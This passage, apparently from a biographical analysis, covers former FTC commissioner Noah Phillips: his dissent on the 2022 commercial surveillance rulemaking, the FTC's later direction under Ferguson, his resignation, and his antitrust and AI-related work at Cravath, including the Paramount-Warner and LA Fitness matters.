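The commissioners voted 3–2 to publish the notice, with Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya in favor. Phillips wrote, "I don't think we should do this," and repeated that national privacy law was a job for Congress, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Faces New Partisan, Legal Headwinds in Writing Privacy Rules* (2022). A House committee had approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2 that summer. SC Magazine's *FTC kicks off potentially massive new regulation on commercial surveillance* reported that Phillips said he was "heartened" by the bill and hoped the FTC would do nothing to upset it.

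Wilson voted no for a somewhat different reason. She had earlier been open to FTC privacy rules, but feared that opponents of the bill would use the notice as an excuse to derail it. If the bill had failed first, she might well have voted yes. Phillips probably would not have, because he objected to the FTC making these choices at all.

He also thought the proposal was too vague and could overreach, according to Shepardson (2022) in *U.S. consumer watchdog considers crackdown on collection of consumer information*. According to the CRS briefing, Phillips was concerned that the agency seemed to be considering bans on targeted advertising, facial recognition and automated decision-making, although it had never found any of these practices unfair.

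This objection is only partly convincing. The notice did not propose a ban, and Section 18 requires the FTC to ask for public comment before it proposes a rule. The agency also does not need a past case against a practice, because it can rely on other information showing a widespread pattern of unfair or deceptive conduct. But a practice is harder to prove unfair if no case has ever been brought against it, and 95 questions were a lot to cover in one rule. Kelley Drye's *The FTC's Privacy Rulemaking* called the notice broad and a rule "unlikely" any time soon. Experts told Bloomberg that the process could take nearly a decade.

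### The case for rules

At the privacy conference in April 2022 where Phillips also spoke, Khan said that the scale of data collection had changed what was at stake. Companies could now record everything from keystrokes to health and location, she said, and the general lack of legal limits had created a booming trade in that data. She rejected the idea that free services required this, because companies had chosen to make their money that way. Phillips replied that the word "surveillance" made people think of J. Edgar Hoover's FBI spying on activists, according to AdExchanger's *The FTC's Lina Khan And Noah Phillips Discuss The Data Privacy Stalemate*.

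The dispute over the word matters less than the argument Khan made next, in August. She said that companies gain power over people by knowing far more about them than they know about the companies. When a lender or an employer uses the data, a person can lose a loan or a job, so the harm goes well beyond a "subjective preference for privacy". This argument is stronger than the one Phillips was answering because it does not depend on anyone disliking targeted ads, and it addresses the automated decisions that he thought the FTC would struggle to reach. It does not show that the FTC, rather than Congress, should write the rules, but it makes waiting harder to justify.

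Slaughter said that until there was a privacy law, the FTC had "a duty to use all our tools", and that a public record would help Congress too. In spring 2023, after Phillips had left, she told an advertising industry meeting that clear rules were a fairer way to tell companies what the law requires. She was puzzled that the industry complained about both legal uncertainty and rulemaking, according to AdExchanger's *Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter Clears The Air About The FTC's 'Scary' Rulemaking Process*.

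Phillips's comparison with speed limits supports Slaughter on this point, since a rule is one way to post the limit, though he would say that Congress should post it. They agreed on more than their votes suggest. Slaughter also said the FTC could not prohibit conduct it had no existing power to punish, or act "based on vibes".

Angel defends the new approach in more general terms, after studying 112 documents that the FTC published between May 2018 and January 2025. She finds that the agency moved from protecting individual privacy choices to limiting companies' power over the data economy. She traces the change to arguments Slaughter made from 2019, two years before Khan became chair, and judges it "both timely and necessary" in the age of AI. On this view, consent does little when people cannot understand how companies will use their data or have no realistic way to refuse.

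The study is good evidence of how thinking at the FTC changed and who started the change. It draws on documents selected for their relevance to privacy and surveillance, and its findings were checked in informal conversations with former FTC employees. Counting documents cannot settle whether the change was necessary, which is a matter of judgment, and Phillips's question about who should make such choices remains open.

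### What became of the rulemaking

The FTC received more than 10,000 comments by the end of November 2022 but never proposed a rule. In June 2024, more than 30 civil rights and digital rights groups urged Khan to act before the presidential term ended. In *30+ civil rights organizations call on FTC Chair Khan* (2024), the director of Fight for the Future said, "We've been waiting two years." Congress did not pass the privacy bill either, so neither Phillips's approach nor Khan's produced national rules.

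Khan left in January 2025, and President Trump made Andrew Ferguson chairman. Angel describes the rulemaking as apparently defunct. The FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) mentions it only in a footnote listing rules that the public had commented on. It also says that Congress created the agency to be "a cop on the beat" and "not to make the rules", which is close to what Phillips told the Senate in 2018. Courts had by then thrown out three rules completed under Khan, including the car dealer rule that Phillips had helped to propose and the non-compete rule.

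The FTC's head of consumer protection said in January 2026 that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among the agency's planned rules, according to National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026). Swift's *One year in, Trump FTC focused on kids privacy, light-touch AI rules* (2026) found that the agency was also paying much less attention to privacy in online advertising.

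The agency still pursues general policy on data, however. By September 2026, Ferguson had proposed disclosure requirements for personalized pricing, in which a company uses a customer's data to set that customer's price. MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026) reports that a technology trade group asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, citing a lack of evidence of "a widespread problem". The opinion piece *Trump FTC Disappoints with Khan-tinued Biz Reg* (Palomarez, 2026) likens the proposal to Khan's approach.

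The FTC cited Phillips by name when it withdrew its 2021 statement on health apps. *Rescission of Policy Statement* points to his dissent and Wilson's as signs that the statement was contentious from the start. But it also says that the statement had brought little benefit and that a 2024 rule had replaced it, so the dissents were at most a supporting reason for the withdrawal.

### Ferguson's partial dissent on AI

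Ferguson had joined the FTC in April 2024, in Phillips's former seat. That September, the agency published a staff report on data collection by social media and video streaming companies. The report called for comprehensive federal legislation on AI, partly because automated systems can make discriminatory decisions that even their developers struggle to explain. Ferguson voted to publish the report but dissented from its sections on AI and targeted advertising in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024).

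He argued that existing law already covered the harm. Civil rights and credit laws forbid discrimination whether a person or a computer makes the decision, and the report had not identified a gap in them. He thought neither the creators of AI nor its would-be regulators really understood it yet, and that early regulation would slow innovation and protect the largest technology companies from new rivals. He wrote that the time for comprehensive AI legislation might come, but for now the agency should enforce the laws it had. He also accused AI safety teams at technology companies of building political bias into their products, a subject Phillips did not discuss in his 2022 interviews.

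Much of this resembles Phillips's views, especially the preference for existing law and the worry about entrenching large companies. Ferguson also defended targeted advertising to adults and supported a national privacy law, as Phillips did. But he was far more alarmed about data collection, and his description of that problem, though not of AI, was closer to Khan's. He wrote of an "online privacy crisis", used the term "commercial surveillance", and said that many adults could not realistically avoid these services. He also warned that supposedly anonymous data can often be traced back to a person "with trivial effort", which weakens the case for Phillips's 2018 suggestion that such data should get lighter treatment.

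### Resignation

Phillips had already announced that he was leaving when he voted against the surveillance notice. On 8 August 2022, three days before the FTC announced the notice, he wrote to Biden that he intended to resign in the fall, about a year before his term expired. In his public announcement, *Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips* (2022), he praised his colleagues and gave no reason for leaving. He told Politico that "now is the right time for me and my family", according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican FTC Commissioner Noah Phillips to step down from Lina Khan-led agency* (2022).

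ITIF adds that his colleagues' unwillingness to compromise was another factor, naming the consumer welfare standard, rulemaking and mergers among the points of dispute. Its interpretation that the lack of collegiality "forced his resignation" goes further than anything the think tank quotes from him. He said that the agency's discussions had lately lacked "the serious discussion of counterargument", and he had complained to Abbott in March that commissioners got fewer memos and less time to consider them. His family was the only reason he gave for leaving, though frustration may well have played a part.

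Koenig (2022), in *FTC's Phillips To Depart And Leave Agency With 1 Republican*, wrote that opposition to the Democrats' overhaul had defined Phillips's last year and a half. Bloomberg Law noted in *FTC's Phillips Steps Down, Leaves Agency With Republican Vacancy* (2022) that he had also voted a second time against the monopoly case against Meta. His resignation took effect on 14 October 2022, leaving Wilson as the only Republican alongside three Democrats. She resigned the following March, and the FTC then had no Republican commissioner for almost a year.

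## Private practice since October 2022

On 17 October 2022, three days after Phillips left the FTC, Cravath announced that he would return as a partner and co-chair its antitrust practice. He started in December, in the office the firm was opening in Washington. Faiza Saeed, the firm's presiding partner, said that his perspective on "the current antitrust and regulatory landscape" would be invaluable to clients. The announcement also named five other partners who had held senior posts at federal agencies, including Christine Varney, a former FTC commissioner and former head of antitrust at the Justice Department.

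Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing a client before the government in a specific case they worked on personally in office. Senior officials must also wait a year before pressing any client's case with their old agency, which for Phillips meant until October 2023.

Most public information about his clients comes from the firm's own profile of him, which lists many of them but not what he did for each.

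### What an antitrust lawyer does in a merger

Phillips represented Wiz in its $32 billion sale to Google, one of the largest deals on the list. Wiz sells software that finds security weaknesses in the data and programs that businesses keep in the cloud. Cravath calls the deal the largest cybersecurity acquisition ever.

In a deal of this size, the antitrust lawyers start work before the companies sign anything. The seller needs to know how likely regulators are to block the sale and how long their review might take, because a startup may lose staff and customers if it waits a year for a sale that then fails. The seller's lawyers estimate that risk and help negotiate who bears it. The contract might require the buyer to sell part of its business if regulators insist, or to pay the seller a fee if they stop the deal.

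The companies then notify both the FTC and the Justice Department, and usually have to wait thirty days before closing. One of the two agencies reviews the deal. Wiz's software also protects data that customers keep with Amazon and Microsoft, Google's rivals in the cloud business, so the agency reviewing the Google and Wiz deal would ask whether Google might have a reason to make the software work less well there. Lawyers for the companies would look for documents and economic evidence to show that this was unlikely.

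If the agency still has concerns after thirty days, it sends a "second request" for internal documents and data, which can take months to answer. The companies cannot close the deal until they have complied and a further waiting period has passed. Their lawyers negotiate how much they must hand over, prepare executives to testify, and argue the case to the agency's staff and then to its leaders.

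The agency can let the deal through, accept a settlement or sue. Under the Clayton Act, the main federal law on mergers, it has to show that the deal may substantially lessen competition. At the FTC, Phillips voted on whether to bring such suits, so he knows the final stage from the agency's side.

The Wiz sale has presumably closed, since Cravath's profile lists three of Phillips's other deals as pending but not that one. One of the three is DoorDash's purchase of Instacart for about $17 billion, announced on 29 October 2026, in which Phillips represents Instacart. Regulators may examine this deal more closely than the Wiz sale, because DoorDash and Instacart both deliver groceries and so compete more directly than Google and Wiz did.

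### Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery

Phillips also represented Paramount when it bought Warner Bros. Discovery. The merger passed federal review but still ended up in court. Warner had agreed in December 2025 to sell its studio and streaming business to Netflix. Paramount responded with a hostile bid for the whole company, including CNN. Warner's leaders kept backing Netflix until Paramount raised its offer to $31 a share and Netflix withdrew. Paramount and Warner signed a merger agreement on 27 February 2026. The price was $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion with Warner's debt, according to *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (Grantham-Philips, 2026).

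The Justice Department cleared the Paramount-Warner deal without conditions, but its decision does not bind the states, which can bring their own suits under the Clayton Act. California and eleven other states did so in July (Stan, *12 states sue to block the $110bn Paramount-Warner deal*, 2026). They settled in September (AP, *States settle lawsuit over Paramount-Warner merger, clearing key hurdle*, 2026).

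The merger closed on 6 October (Manfredi, 2026, *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery's $110 Billion Merger Closes*). The combined company took the name Skydance and owns CBS, CNN and two of the oldest Hollywood studios. The states settled, so the outcome is a success for Paramount's lawyers but does not show whether the merger harms competition. Grantham-Philips wrote that the merger further concentrates power in an industry that a handful of companies already ran.

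Phillips had also worked on Paramount's previous merger, representing a special committee of its board when Skydance acquired the company in 2025. Boards set up such committees so that directors without a personal stake in a deal can judge it on behalf of the other shareholders.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Phillips also defends companies that the FTC or the Justice Department suspects of breaking the law. This work involves answering the agency's demands for documents and trying to persuade its staff not to bring a case. He represented the advertising company Dentsu when the FTC investigated alleged anticompetitive behavior in digital advertising, a business whose economic value he had defended as a commissioner. Cravath does not report how the investigation ended.

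The profile does not name most of his other clients in investigations, which is common because agencies usually keep investigations confidential. The unnamed clients include a technology company and a healthcare software company, both under investigation by the FTC, and a public company in a criminal antitrust investigation by the Justice Department.

He also represented Tesla in proposed class actions alleging that the company had monopolized access to the parts and services needed to repair its cars. Such claims rest on the idea that customers can choose among carmakers before they buy, but may have no alternative to the manufacturer once the car needs repair. The profile describes this work in the past tense and does not give the litigation's status.

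Phillips's best-documented case against his old agency is the FTC's suit against Fitness International, which runs the LA Fitness gyms. The FTC sued in August 2025 over how hard it was to cancel a membership. Customers could join online, but the agency alleged that for years they could cancel only by bringing a printed form to one particular manager during limited weekday hours or by sending a notice by certified or registered mail. The FTC also alleged that the company trained staff to refuse cancellations by phone or email, and that members who stopped payments through their bank were charged again, often under new account numbers. The commissioners approved the suit 3–0.

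The FTC relies on Section 5 and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires companies that sell subscriptions online to offer a simple way to stop the charges. In its *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), the agency seeks money as well as a court order. The Act matters because it still lets the FTC recover money after the 2021 Supreme Court ruling that Phillips called very reasonable.

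Fitness International argued in December 2025 that the act covers only online commerce, not brick-and-mortar businesses, according to Kim (2025), in *LA Fitness Says FTC Can't Expand Online Shopping Law*. At a hearing in April 2026, its lawyer said that members could now cancel on the website in fewer clicks than it took to join, that the gym had recommended certified mail but not required it, and that the complaint contained no real allegations of harm. The FTC answered that the company had not offered online cancellation until it learned of the investigation.

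The judge seemed to side with the agency. Kim (2026) reported in *LA Fitness Fights Uphill To Toss FTC's Gym Cancellation Suit* that the judge had already issued a tentative order refusing to dismiss the case, in which he noted that the gym had gone many years without online cancellation. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's account of the hearing, *LA Fitness and the FTC Square Off Over Gym Membership Cancellation*, concluded that the company would have difficulty getting the suit dismissed. But refusing to dismiss a case means only that the alleged conduct would be illegal if proven. In November 2026, Cravath's profile still listed the case as current.

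In this suit, the FTC is doing much of what Phillips recommended as a commissioner. It is suing one company over specific conduct, partly under a law that Congress wrote for the purpose. The agency also issued a general rule on cancellations in 2024, but a federal appeals court threw it out in July 2025 because the FTC had not followed the required procedure. In March 2026, the agency asked for public comment on a possible replacement and cited LA Fitness as an example, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. The gym's arguments are not necessarily Phillips's own views, since a defense lawyer argues for the client, and a different lawyer spoke for the company at the April hearing.

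### His comments on the OpenAI investigation

According to Cravath, Phillips often speaks and writes about AI and which of its risks enforcement or regulation might address. In July 2023, after news leaked that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, he discussed the investigation in a Yahoo Finance interview, *FTC broadens tech crackdowns to AI regulation* (2023). The FTC was examining whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law by scraping public data and publishing false information, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (Hamilton, 2023).

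Phillips explained that the leaked document was a civil investigative demand, which orders a company to hand over information and is only "the beginning of a process". The FTC wanted to know how OpenAI trained and used its models, assessed their risks, and handled privacy and data security. Phillips described AI as "a kind of software that is now ubiquitous in the economy". He said it could "supercharge" many business processes and help people learn, but also presented some risks.

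Asked which risk the FTC should treat as the biggest, he did not pick one and went back to describing what the agency appeared to be interested in. He was similarly careful about competition, presenting the possibility that algorithms might help companies fix prices as the agency's concern, although he had raised the subject himself in 2018. He thought the most important AI-related enforcement during his time at the FTC was probably its challenge to Nvidia's purchase of Arm, because Nvidia's chips do much of the computing for AI.

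Phillips treated the OpenAI investigation as an ordinary use of the FTC's existing powers over deceptive claims, unfair practices and data security, which is consistent with his position in office. He did not object to the investigation or call for new AI laws or rules. The interview does not make clear what he thinks the government should do about harm from AI that the existing powers do not cover.

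He was more direct about antitrust in general. He said the FTC had become much more active under Khan, or at least talked much more about being active, and not only toward large technology companies. He questioned the agency's view that the government had enforced the antitrust laws too little, and thought history did not necessarily support its claim that more enforcement helps the economy grow. He gave no examples in the short interview. As the interviewer pointed out, he was by then working for companies that wanted their mergers approved, so he had a professional interest in this conclusion. But he had opposed much of Khan's program before he had any clients, and there is no sign that the new job changed his mind.

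Phillips has also spoken publicly about antitrust more broadly. In August 2024, he discussed its history and enforcement on a legal podcast, according to Cravath's *Noah Joshua Phillips Featured on “Advisory Opinions” Podcast* (2024). In September 2026, he spoke on a panel about the past, present and future of American antitrust at Fordham University's annual antitrust conference.

### AI in his legal practice

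Cravath added AI to its description of Phillips's work some time between 2023 and 2026. A 2023 conference biography, which closely follows Cravath's wording, says he advises on mergers, business conduct, investigations, and "data security and privacy". A June 2026 version, used by both Cravath and a Stanford conference for company directors, adds artificial intelligence, consumer protection and cybersecurity.

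Law firms write these biographies to attract clients, so the change is better evidence of what companies wanted advice about than of how much AI work Phillips does. None of the named matters on his list is mainly a dispute about AI. One of the closest is a relatively small deal, the $610 million sale of The Browser Company to the software company Atlassian. The Browser Company makes Dia, a web browser built around an AI assistant. Phillips may do more AI work for clients the firm does not name, or give advice that never leads to a public case.

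His page on the firm's website also lists work for the co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Cravath advised them on governance matters during Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026, which the firm valued at $1.5 trillion. The page also carries other news about the firm's clients, and it does not describe any role for Phillips in the Anthropic work.

His role is clearer in a discussion on 20 October 2026 about agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks such as shopping or booking travel with little supervision. Cravath hosted it in New York with the Agentic Futures Initiative, and Phillips moderated it with the group's executive director, Ryan Dattilo. The speakers were two senior FTC officials, David Shaw from the Bureau of Competition and Levi Swank from the Bureau of Consumer Protection. They discussed how AI agents are changing markets and the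 FTC's priorities, and what companies should consider as these systems become more capable.

Both bureaus had reason to send someone. If an AI agent signs its user up for an unwanted subscription, consumer protection lawyers have to work out whether the seller misled anyone and who is responsible. Antitrust lawyers might ask whether a large shopping site can lock out other companies' agents in favor of its own. Cravath published only a short summary of the event, which does not include Phillips's answers to such questions.
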